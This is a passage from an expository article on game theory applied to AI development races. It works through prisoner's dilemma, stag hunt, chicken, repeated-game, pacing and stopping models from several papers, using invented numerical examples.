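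The game becomes chicken only if the labs make each other more dangerous than they would be alone. That could happen if each lab cut its testing because the other was close behind, or if the race provoked sabotage or war.

### Deploying early or waiting for a rival

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show how a single model of two AI firms can produce complements or substitutes. Each firm has a new system that may be unsafe. It can deploy the system in the first of two periods, or test it first and perhaps deploy it in the second. Deployment in the first period reveals whether the system is safe. If it is unsafe, it causes harm, and the firm pays part of the cost and withdraws it. A firm that waits runs private tests, which detect an unsafe system with some probability and never flag a safe one. It can also observe what happens to its rival. If both systems turn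 out to be safe, a firm that deployed first keeps more than half the market against a rival that deploys later.

The following example uses invented numbers in their formulas. There is a 55% chance that both systems are unsafe and a 45% chance that both are safe. A safe system earns 100 per period for a firm that holds the whole market. An unsafe system costs 100, which the firms split equally if both have deployed. Both periods count equally.

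| First deployer's later share | Tests detect an unsafe system | Both wait | Lone deployer | Lone waiter | Both deploy | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Always | 22.5 | 14.75 | 20.25 | 17.5 | Both wait |
| 70% | Always | 22.5 | 21.5 | 13.5 | 17.5 | Both wait; both deploy |
| 80% | Always | 22.5 | 26 | 9 | 17.5 | Both deploy |
| 55% | 70% of the time | 8.5 | 14.75 | 20.25 | 17.5 | One deploys and the other waits |

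In the three rows with perfect tests, the firms can safely learn everything that deploying early would teach them, so both would be better off if both waited. If being first brings only a small advantage, waiting is dominant. If the advantage is large, deploying is dominant and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the advantage is in between, the game is a stag hunt, in which each firm deploys only because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this outcome a race to the bottom driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out.

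The firms' choices are complements here, as the labs' choices are in the running example, but for a different reason. A firm that deploys alone bears the whole expected loss of the first period, but splits it with its rival if both deploy.

The last row has the same small advantage as the first, but the tests are less reliable. Somebody now has to deploy to find out whether the technology is safe, and each firm would prefer the other to do it. If the rival deploys, waiting is better, by 20.25 to 17.5, because the rival's experience reveals what the tests might miss. If the rival waits, deploying is better, by 14.75 to 8.5. As in chicken, each firm does best by doing the opposite of its rival, but here the firm that waits gets more than the firm that deploys.

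Sometimes neither firm deploys. If the chance of an unsafe system in the last row rises to 60%, a firm that deploys alone expects a payoff of 2, while each firm expects 4.7 if both wait. Both therefore wait, even though their combined payoff would be 20 if one deployed and only 9.4 if neither did. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, which complicates the common assumption that competition always makes AI companies move too fast.

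"Insufficient" here means insufficient for the firms' joint profits. The public may bear much more of the harm than the firms do. The paper finds that when that harm is large and later payoffs do not count for too much, society does best if neither firm deploys early. The result also relies on firms being able to withdraw an unsafe system and stay in business. A lab can learn from a rival's failed product launch, but not much from a disaster like the one in the running example, which leaves both labs with nothing.

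The number of equilibria also depends on how similar the two systems are. In the third row, there would be two equilibria instead of one if the two systems' safety were independent. The systems would less often both be safe, so a firm would less often face a rival in the second period, and a head start would be worth less. Choi and colleagues therefore expect a race to the bottom to become more likely as AI companies build on the same methods.

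### Which game are the labs in?

Commentators often describe the race to build advanced AI as a prisoner's dilemma, as Transformer did after Davos. Formal work on the United States and China often starts with the same game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, begins with a game played once in which mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the situation worse. Root finds possible conditions for cooperation only after adding existential and systemic risks that accumulate.

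An earlier RAND report has the reading in its title, although its model does not always support it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, suppose that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI first, for a payoff of A, while the other gets B. Each can develop at a baseline speed or accelerate. A baseline country facing an accelerating one comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c. Accelerating alone is then worthwhile if

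(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, accelerating raises a country's expected share of the benefits by 0.3 × 80 = 24. If c is below 24, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 24, the game is a stag hunt with two pure equilibria, and both countries prefer the one in which neither accelerates. Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in either case, because c doesn't affect a country's choice when its rival accelerates. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

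The inequality is useful because it separates the disagreement into three quantities that people can argue about: how much being first is worth, how much speed improves the chance of being first, and how bad the risk created by speed is. People who think the first two are large and the third is small will see a prisoner's dilemma.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for an American race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, undermines itself. That case assumes that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They say that a technology able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be an existential threat to its own maker if it escaped control. Rivals who saw it coming would have reason to attack the data centres before it was finished, and its controllers would have so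 much power at home that democracy might not survive. On their account, raising the value of being first also raises the danger, so a country that cares about survival should prefer mutual restraint and race only if it believes others will. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

For the game to be a stag hunt, a country that races alone must do worse than it would under mutual restraint. The three dangers are relevant evidence because they all threaten a country that races alone. Katzke and Futerman also argue that competition makes developers rush, which increases the danger. This makes mutual racing worse, but it doesn't deter a country whose rival is holding back.

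The argument also needs numbers that they don't supply, and they take no position on how likely loss of control is. As the thresholds above show, a small probability can be enough if the disaster is bad enough, but it has to be large enough relative to the gains. Advocates of racing could accept every step of the argument and still think the risk worth taking. The argument is also about countries, whereas labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't expect military attacks from each other. Between two labs in one country, it would rest mainly on loss of control and perhaps on what would happen to a company that suddenly held that much power.

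Losing to the other side can be unbearable, as people often say in reply to proposals for restraint, without the game being a prisoner's dilemma. In a simplified version of the example, nobody gets anything if neither side builds the technology, the winner gets W, and a disaster has a payoff of −D. If the probability of disaster is *d*, a lone racer expects (1 − *d*)W − *d*D, which is worse than mutual restraint when *d* is greater than W/(W + D). If disaster is twenty times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is just under 5%. The payoff from losing doesn't affect this threshold, because a side whose rival is restrained isn't at risk of losing. Dread of losing therefore increases the fear in the game but not the greed, and gives a side a strong reason to race if it thinks the other is racing or can't tell.

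*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also presents the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, but rejects the premise that racing is dominant. It argues that racing increases various risks and that its benefits may be smaller than advocates suppose. Both claims concern payoffs, and either could turn the game into a stag hunt. The paper's main argument, however, is that racing makes opponents more likely to race. That is a reason for restraint only if the rival can observe and respond, so it doesn't apply to a one-shot game in which both sides choose at once.

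Everyone in the dispute so far assumes that both labs would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Someone who thinks slower development would lead to many deaths, for instance by delaying cures, may disagree. When racing increases the prize by half, the running example is deadlock if *d* is below one third, a prisoner's dilemma from there to about 0.58, and a stag hunt above that. Whether the labs would prefer mutual restraint depends largely on what restraint involves. Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI arrives at either speed, so a slower pace gives up none of its benefits. Katzke and Futerman want states to agree not to build superintelligence, which would mean giving up any benefits it would bring, at least for a time.

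The labs may also disagree about *d*. Suppose that lab A's leaders put it at 0.2 and lab B's put it at 0.5, and that each lab knows the other's view. Racing is dominant for lab A. Lab B would restrain itself if lab A did, but it knows that lab A will race, so it races too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma. Both labs would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but one sufficiently confident lab is enough to stop mutual restraint from being an equilibrium.

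The same effect occurs when each lab believes it is the more careful one. Suppose each puts the risk of disaster at 20% if it races alone, but at 50% if its rival races, whether or not it joins in. Each then expects 64 from racing alone and 50 from mutual restraint. If its rival races, it expects 25 from racing and 10 from restraint. Both labs therefore see racing as dominant. An outsider who thought them equally careless, and put the risk at 50% if either raced, would see the game as a stag hunt.

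### Moving from one game to another

Changing the payoffs can change which game the labs are playing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate. Four of them concern payoffs: a better result from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that defects alone, and a worse result from mutual defection. The fifth is trust that the others will cooperate.

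In the prisoner's dilemma with *d* = 0.2, a lab gets 50 if both restrain, 64 if it races alone, 16 if it restrains alone and 40 if both race. A penalty of 15 on a lone racer reduces its payoff to 49, just below the 50 from mutual restraint, and turns the game into a stag hunt. Giving each lab an extra 15 when both restrain has the same effect.

If a government guaranteed 45 to a lab that restrains while its rival races, that lab would no longer gain by racing too, since mutual racing would give it only 40. But a lab with a restrained rival would still want to race, for 64 instead of 50. The result is chicken, in which one lab races and the other restrains and receives the guarantee. Making mutual racing worse, say by lowering its payoff from 40 to 10, also produces chicken. Neither measure can make mutual restraint an equilibrium by itself, because racing alone would still give a lab more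 than mutual restraint.

Trust between the labs does not change the payoffs. It would not help in the original prisoner's dilemma, because a lab that was certain its rival would show restraint would still gain 14 by racing. Once the penalty is added, trust could determine which outcome the labs reach.

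## Racing and restraint over time

AI labs choose between racing and restraint with each new system, after seeing some of what the other did before. If one lab races this year, its rival may respond by racing next year. That prospect can make restraint worthwhile even if racing is the dominant strategy in any single year.

### Repeating a prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma version of the running example, where *d* = 0.2, each lab gets 50 if both restrain and 40 if both race. If only one races, it gets 64 and the other gets 16. Suppose the labs play this game every year, with no fixed final year, and lose only that year's payoff if a disaster happens. Each lab could then follow a strategy called *grim trigger*, in which it restrains until either lab races, and races every year after that.

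Whether this works depends on the *discount factor*, δ, which is what a payoff of 1 next year is worth to a lab today. It reflects both the lab's impatience and the chance that the competition will end before then. A lab that values next year's payoffs at 90% of this year's, and sees an 80% chance that the competition will last that long, has a discount factor of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Against a rival that follows grim trigger, a lab that always restrains gets 50 a year, which is worth 50/(1 − δ) in total. A lab that races gets 64 this year and 40 in every later year, which is worth 64 + 40δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

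δ ≥ (64 − 50)/(64 − 40) ≈ 0.58.

With a discount factor of 0.9, restraint is worth 500 and racing 424. At 0.5, restraint is worth 100 and racing 104, so the threat of future racing is too weak to sustain restraint.

Both labs following grim trigger is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.58. Repeating the game therefore adds equilibria with restraint, but both labs racing every year is still an equilibrium however patient they are, because a lab whose rival always races only loses by restraining.

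The threshold rises if the labs are slow to notice each other's racing. If a lab can race alone for two years before its rival responds, δ² has to be at least 0.58, so δ has to be at least 0.76. If the response takes four years, δ has to be at least 0.87.

If both labs know which year is the last, they race in every year. Racing is dominant in the final year whatever happened before, so no threat about that year can influence what the labs do the year before. They therefore race in the second-to-last year too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. Grim trigger could not sustain restraint in this game if the labs expected the competition to end at a known date, for example because one of them would then have won for good.

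So far a disaster has cost one year's payoff. If it ends the game instead, a lab that races also risks all its later payoffs. Mutual racing is then worth 40/(1 − 0.8δ), because the game survives each year with probability 0.8. Racing first against a lab that plays grim trigger is worth 64 + 0.8δ × 40/(1 − 0.8δ), and restraint is better if δ is at least about 0.39.

If δ is at least 0.58, the labs can sustain restraint without the threat of retaliation. Even against a rival that would never retaliate, racing for one year is worth 64 + 0.8δ × 50/(1 − δ), which is no more than the 50/(1 − δ) from restraint. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in any one year but a stag hunt over the labs' whole future. For example, when δ is 0.9 and each lab picks one action permanently, a lab expects 500 if both restrain, 229 if it races alone, 57 if it restrains alone and 143 if both race.

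### The folk theorem

Grim trigger supports many patterns of play besides constant restraint. According to the *folk theorem*, if a pattern of play gives each player a higher average payoff than it can guarantee itself whatever the other does, and the players are patient enough, some equilibrium produces those averages. In the original repeated game, where a disaster wipes out one year's payoff, each lab can guarantee itself 40 a year, because a lab that always races never gets less.

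Some of these equilibria are lopsided. Suppose both labs restrain for three years out of four, and in the fourth lab A races while lab B restrains. Lab A averages 53.5 a year and lab B averages 41.5. If lab B is patient enough, it will accept this, because refusing would start a permanent race and leave it with 40 a year. Both labs could also race every other year and average 45 each. Because patience allows all of these equilibria, it makes restraint possible but the outcome harder to predict.

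The theorem applies to games that start afresh each round, so it doesn't fit a technology race. *IAEA Solution* (2022) points out that repeated-game models leave out the stocks of arms or knowledge that carry over from one period to the next and are essential to arms races. A lab that raced last year starts this year ahead. Danger can also build up from round to round, as it does in the two-company race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

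### Threats that a lab would carry out

Grim trigger relies on a threat, and a threat can support a Nash equilibrium even if no one would want to carry it out. In the chicken version of the running example, a lab that faces a racing rival gets 16 from restraint and 10 from racing. If lab A chooses first and lab B sees its choice, lab B could announce that it will race whatever lab A does. If lab A believes this, its best response is to restrain, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if lab A raced anyway, lab B would do better to restrain than to carry out its threat.

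A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes empty threats of this kind. It is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other from every point the game could reach, including points the players never expect to reach. Grim trigger meets this standard in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Once either lab has raced, each expects the other to race forever, so its best response is to race too.

In a *Markov-perfect equilibrium*, each strategy must also depend only on the current state of the game, such as each lab's capability, and not on past play. In the plain repeated prisoner's dilemma, nothing carries over from year to year, so a Markov strategy cannot punish past racing and both labs always race. If a disaster would end the game and δ is at least 0.58, constant restraint is also Markov-perfect, because neither lab needs the threat of punishment to hold back.

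### Keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, uses both kinds of equilibrium to study *pacing*, the proposal to keep frontier capability from advancing faster than safety. In the model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and the preparedness of institutions, advances at a constant speed *g* below 1.

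Disaster can occur only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. Above the threshold, the *hazard rate* of disaster stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further ahead of safety. (A rate of 0.1 a year means roughly a 10% chance of disaster in a year.) A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because systems above the threshold remain dangerous until safety catches up.

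A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βB). Here α is how strongly the firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. Under the model's assumption that α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

The paper compares two pairs of strategies. In the racing pair, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing pair, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader picks the best moment to slow down and wait. Once they are level on the threshold, both advance at speed *g*. If they are level above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, unless they are so far above it that the losses from waiting would exceed the gains. In that case they race on, so firms that delay too long can lose the chance to pace.

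The result depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the true hazard, which may rise. The third column of the table uses the paper's example, with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | General condition | In the example | Markov-perfect equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing; none in which level firms pace forever |
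| Intermediate | Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| High | Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing; always racing is not an equilibrium |

The lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra profit growth the firms get if both race instead of pacing. The hazard must be at least that large to make pacing worthwhile. The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)α, the growth a leader gives up by slowing to the speed of safety when its rival will race regardless. The leader gets no offsetting gain because its rival doesn't slow down. The cutoffs differ by (1 − *g*)β, and both equilibria exist between them because each firm's progress hurts the other.

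In the example, the effective hazard is 0.9, so both racing and pacing are equilibria. The leader starts on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival starts at 0.10. Suppose the leader slows to the speed of safety while its rival races until it catches up. Whether the leader gains by slowing down depends on what the rival does once they are level. Racing from the start would give the leader a total payoff of 0.3448 per unit of its initial rate of profit. If the rival keeps racing after it catches up and the leader joins it, the leader gets 0.3396, so it would do better not to slow down. If the rival joins the leader in pacing instead, the paper's formulas give the leader about 0.370.

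In the running example, mutual racing is an equilibrium however high the danger. The high-hazard region of this model differs because the leader controls the frontier. If the leader slows down, there is less danger until its rival catches up, and if the hazard is high enough, this safer period is worth losing the lead. A threat to race in every situation is therefore not credible, because a firm that found itself ahead would want to slow down. Two exactly level firms are more like the labs in the running example, since neither can reduce the danger alone if the other is certain to race.

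Faster safety progress favours pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, which favours racing, but the paper proves that this effect never dominates. More patient firms are also more willing to pace if the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, because they care more about the dangerous later stages of a race. Racing can remain an equilibrium despite either change. When the hazard rises in proportion to the distance, this can happen even if safety advances almost as fast as capability.

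Grim trigger adds less here than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The paper shows that, when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as mutual racing. This condition gives the same lower cutoff as before. Each firm immediately sees when the other speeds up, so a firm that breaks away gets no period of racing alone for the threat to deter.

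Strategies that depend on history can also support outcomes other than pacing. If the hazard is constant, lies between the cutoffs and is small enough relative to α, there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both get higher payoffs than under pacing. The firms are cooperating, but outsiders who would suffer from a disaster might well prefer pacing.

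### Progress that rivals cannot see

Real labs keep new systems internal before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this as a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. Profits and danger come only from deployed systems, and a firm learns of its rival's progress only when the rival deploys. Each firm paces as long as everything it has seen is consistent with the other pacing, and otherwise races.

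A firm that cheats can therefore race undetected for the length of the delay. When its rival responds, the cheating firm leads by (1 − *g*) times the delay. It keeps that lead because both firms then race at full speed.

Pacing is not an equilibrium at any delay if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it is an equilibrium at every delay if the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff. If the effective hazard is between the cutoffs and the actual hazard never exceeds the upper one, pacing is an equilibrium only up to some maximum delay. Mutual racing is a Nash equilibrium in all these cases.

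The maximum delay is sensitive to the hazard. In the earlier example, the firms discount the future at a rate of 3 per unit of time. If the hazard is instead constant above the threshold, the formula gives a maximum delay of 0.61 time units for a hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 for a hazard of 0.6. At a discount rate of 10% a year, one time unit is 30 years, so the hazards are 3% and 2% a year and the maximum delays are about 18 years and a little under three years. These delays are not estimates for real labs, because profits in the example grow by only about 3% a year when both firms race, far less than the recent growth of AI companies. The example does show that a moderate fall in the hazard can greatly increase the need for prompt disclosure.

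A firm may thus gain by committing to reveal its internal progress, because this reassures its rival. The paper mentions embedding outside evaluators in the labs as one way to do this.

### Stopping for good

In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (August 2026), a firm that stops cannot restart. Both firms advance at the same speed until they stop. Danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it disappears once both have stopped.

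Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and that it is common knowledge that both are rational (both know it, both know that both know it, and so on). The race then ends before the frontier passes a ceiling. Below the ceiling, a firm whose rival's technology has frozen at the same level as its own would keep going, because each step raises its profits by a larger proportion than the probability of disaster the step adds. At the ceiling, this stops being true.

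At the ceiling, a firm racing alone would choose to stop. If either firm stops there, the other will see it and stop too. Going further could at best be as profitable as pulling ahead of a rival that never advances, and even that is no longer worth the danger, so neither firm goes past the ceiling.

Racing also continues at least to the point where a monopolist would stop. The model assumes that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own progress, so the last firm still racing has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

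In one of the paper's examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4 as technology advances. If the firms split the market equally whatever they do, the floor and the ceiling are both at a technology level of about 1.0. If a firm can win a larger share by being ahead, competition makes the firms go further, and the formulas can put the floor at about 1.9 and the ceiling at about 3.5.

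The stag hunt version of the running example shows why visible, irreversible stopping helps. Suppose lab A chooses first, and lab B sees the choice and knows that lab A can't change it. Lab B's best response is to match lab A, so lab A gets 50 if it restrains and 25 if it races. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, both labs restrain. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes another 2026 model with a similar result, in which rivals slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower pace.

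### When news of a stop arrives late

The argument for the ceiling fails if firms don't immediately see when a rival stops. In the second part of *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground and remains in danger, because the other firm keeps racing.

Each firm would now like both to stop but would prefer the other to stop first. Economists call this a *war of attrition*. If news travels slowly enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and both racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium.

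The paper works through a case in which the hazard is constant and already high enough that each firm would stop if it knew the other had. The discount rate is 0.1, the hazard is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. If time is in years, a hazard of 1 means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. Per unit of current annual profit, a firm gets 10 if both stop now and about 1.18 if both race forever. It gets only 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does. (These numbers break the paper's own condition that the discount rate exceed α − β, though all the payoffs here are still finite.)

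A firm that stops first gets between 0.74 and 10, depending on how quickly its rival learns that it has stopped. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if this delay averages at least 15 years. With shorter delays, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium. The firms may still overshoot the ceiling while each waits for the other to stop, but the overshoot is small when news travels fast. Outlasting a rival that is about to find out brings little profit, while both firms lose heavily from every extra month of racing.

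A firm would be unlikely to take fifteen years to notice that a competitor had stopped building AI. At least in this example, then, a delay in noticing would hardly ever be enough to trap two firms that were sure of each other's rationality, whereas doubt about the rival would do much more harm.

### Trust in the rival

*Racing to Ruin* next supposes that each firm may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy", but a lab whose leaders believed there was no danger would behave the same way. Each firm knows its own type and assigns some probability to the other being rational.

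Rational firms can coordinate in two ways. They can both stop at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows after learning of it. The two methods require different levels of trust, so there are usually three cases. Neither method works when trust is low, only one works when trust is moderate, and both work when trust is high.

- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race to ruin. Any firm that stopped would be too likely to find itself alone.
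- With intermediate trust, rational firms may stop together immediately, but racing forever is also an equilibrium. Neither firm is willing to stop first.
- With high trust, a firm would rather stop first than race forever. Two rational firms may still both fail to stop, but the probability of that has an upper limit, which falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational.

Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it can also make it harder for the firms to stop together. A firm can keep racing past the agreed moment until it confirms that its rival has stopped. Faster detection makes this more tempting because it shortens the dangerous period of racing while the firm waits. If both firms wait, neither stops and no confirmation ever comes.

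With the numbers above, suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational. If news takes more than 2.3 years on average, stopping together is one of the equilibria. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race to ruin. If it takes less than 0.56 years, stopping first is worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse, even though a large one could help.

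Better monitoring never does this harm if each firm puts the chance above about 12%. Below about 5%, even instant detection wouldn't persuade a firm to stop first.

Such low levels of trust can be enough here because racing is so dangerous that even a small chance of stopping together is worth a lot. Firms that see less danger need more trust. If the hazard is 1 and news takes two years on average, the same formulas imply that every equilibrium is a race to ruin unless each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 9% or more. With the same delay and a hazard of 0.55, the threshold is 44%.

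High trust doesn't make the world safe if the trust is mistaken. The limit on the probability of racing forever applies only when both firms are rational. If each firm has an independent 50% chance of being the type that never stops, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them never stops, in which case disaster is certain.

### When the size of the disaster seems not to matter

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, reaches the much bleaker conclusion mentioned earlier, that a shared disaster deters nobody, however large it is. In his model, the first of two players to deploy AGI wins the prize.

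Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe and D the harm from a disaster. If the second player gets no share of the prize, then

- the leader expects πV − (1 − π)D − I
- the follower expects −(1 − π)D.

A player prefers leading to following if πV is greater than I, because the disaster term is the same in both payoffs and cancels out. But deploying is better than getting nothing only if πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the *suicide region*, where players deploy even though they expect a net loss.

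For example, let V be 60, I be 10, π be 0.5 and D be 100. The leader expects −30 and the follower expects −50, so each player would rather lead. With these values of I, π and D, the suicide region covers prizes from 20 to 120. A worse disaster makes the region larger. If D were 1,000, it would cover prizes from 20 to 1,020.

This comparison leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys. Suppose both could wait and get 0, the benchmark Tan uses to decide whether deployment is worthwhile. Suppose also that if both try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first, so each expects −40. These assumptions give the following payoff table.

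| | Player B waits | Player B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Player A waits | 0, 0 | −50, −30 |
| Player A deploys | −30, −50 | −40, −40 |

This is a stag hunt, as is every other case in the suicide region, because the region consists of the cases where leading is worse than nothing but better than following. Above the region, deploying is the dominant strategy. When a worse disaster enlarges the region, it also widens the range of prizes for which mutual waiting is an equilibrium.

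The opposite conclusions come mainly from what each model assumes about the rival. The shared disaster doesn't explain them, since it ends both firms' profits in Fudenberg and Koh's models too. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as the default, "rather than a strategic choice to be deterred", because he is describing a race that is already under way. His game also ends at the first deployment, so neither player can respond to the other's restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, when one firm slows down its rival may do the same, and the danger deters racing because of that possibility.

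Tan's assumption is reasonable if each player is nearly certain the other will deploy. The low-trust zone of *Racing to Ruin* is a similar case, since every equilibrium there is a race to ruin.

Winner-takes-all competition also encourages early deployment. If the follower received half the prize, neither player would deploy first just to avoid coming second. In the example, a follower's share of about 45% would be enough to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two players together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms lose less by falling behind because a trailing firm keeps earning from its existing technology.

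The disaster term, D, no longer cancels out if each player thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. If each gives its own system a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, and D is 100, the smallest prize that makes a player prefer to lead falls from 20 to 0. It falls further as D rises. A worse potential disaster therefore makes each player more eager to deploy first, to stop its rival from doing so.

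Tan's account is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's when he discusses verification. He writes that if monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could go back to weighing the expected harm from a disaster and would put safety first. He expects this restraint to fail near the end of the race, when a player that sees its rival about to deploy might rush to deploy an unsafe system of its own.

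## Payoff dominance and risk dominance

When *d* is 0.5, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria of the running example, and the definition of an equilibrium gives no reason to expect one more than the other. Game theorists have proposed many stricter definitions, such as subgame perfection, to exclude implausible equilibria, but these don't help here. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) points out that both pure equilibria of a stag hunt are strict, and that a strict equilibrium passes all the established tests of this kind.

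A theory of *equilibrium selection* is meant to identify which equilibrium rational players would reach. The best-known one is in John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). It uses two criteria, payoff dominance and risk dominance, which conflict in the running example.

### The better equilibrium

An equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Mutual restraint gives each lab 50, compared with 25 from mutual racing and 34 from the mixed equilibrium, so it is payoff-dominant. (Chicken has no payoff-dominant equilibrium, because each lab prefers the one in which it races alone.)

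The economist Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining offers an argument for expecting mutual restraint. Both labs know that they would agree to restraint if they could talk, so they should be able to reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group. Each lab chooses alone, and their shared preference for mutual restraint gives each a reason to show restraint only if it expects the other to do so.

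A bet can test your intuition. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but you would need to be 90% sure that the stranger would accept to break even.

### The safer equilibrium

Risk dominance compares how much each lab loses by guessing its rival's choice wrong. In the running example, a lab loses 10 by racing when its rival restrains, and 15 by restraining when its rival races.

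For each equilibrium, Harsanyi and Selten multiply together what each player would lose by switching strategy alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is *risk-dominant*. The product is 10 × 10 = 100 for mutual restraint and 15 × 15 = 225 for mutual racing, so mutual racing is risk-dominant, although it gives each lab half the payoff of mutual restraint.

In a symmetric game, a simpler way to apply the test is to compare a lab's expected payoffs if it thinks its rival is equally likely to choose restraint or racing. Restraint then gives 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 30, and racing gives 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 25 = 32.5.

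A lab's *belief threshold* is the lowest probability of the rival restraining at which restraint is a best response. It equals the loss from departing from mutual racing divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from departing from mutual restraint. Here it is 15/(10 + 15) = 0.6, the same as the probability of restraint in the mixed equilibrium. In a symmetric stag hunt, restraint is risk-dominant if the threshold is below one half.

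Harsanyi and Selten's story about beliefs helps explain why the losses are multiplied. An outside observer knows that one of the two pure equilibria will occur but not what each lab expects, so the observer treats every level of confidence in the rival's restraint from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Lab A restrains only if it is at least 60% confident that lab B will, so the observer gives lab A a 40% chance of restraining, and does the same for lab B. If each lab adopts the observer's forecast of its rival, it races, because a 40% chance of restraint is below the 60% it requires.

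The same procedure works when the labs differ. Suppose lab A's leaders value a disaster at minus 100, while lab B's still value it at zero. Racing alone now leaves lab A 60 worse off than mutual restraint would, so its threshold falls to 15/(60 + 15) = 0.2. The observer gives lab A an 80% chance of restraining and lab B a 40% chance. Lab B restrains because 80% exceeds its threshold of 60%, and lab A restrains because 40% exceeds its threshold of 20%. Comparing the products gives the same result, since restraint's is 60 × 10 = 600 and racing's is 15 × 15 = 225. Mutual restraint can therefore be risk-dominant even if only one lab's leaders fear disaster, provided that the rival lab knows they do.

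Risk dominance does not depend on how much better one equilibrium is than the other. Suppose each lab received a bonus of 1,000 whenever its rival restrained, regardless of its own choice. Mutual restraint would be worth 1,050 to each lab, and mutual racing would still be worth 25. But guessing the rival's move wrong would still reduce a lab's payoff by 10 or 15, so racing would remain risk-dominant.

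Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority when the two criteria conflict, so their 1988 theory selects mutual restraint in the running example. According to Van Damme and Carlsson, Harsanyi and Selten knew the justification for this priority was questionable.

### How the threshold changes with the danger

For other values of *d*, departing alone costs a lab 80*d* − 30 from mutual restraint and 30(1 − *d*) from mutual racing. The two losses add up to 50*d*, so the belief threshold is

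30(1 − *d*)/50*d* = 0.6(1 − *d*)/*d*.

The threshold falls from 90% when *d* is 0.4 to 60% at 0.5, 40% at 0.6 and 15% at 0.8. There are three zones.

| Probability of disaster | Belief threshold | Equilibria | What the criteria select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.375 | Above 100% | Mutual racing only | No choice to make |
| 0.375 to about 0.545 | 100% down to 50% | Both | Payoff dominance: restraint. Risk dominance: racing |
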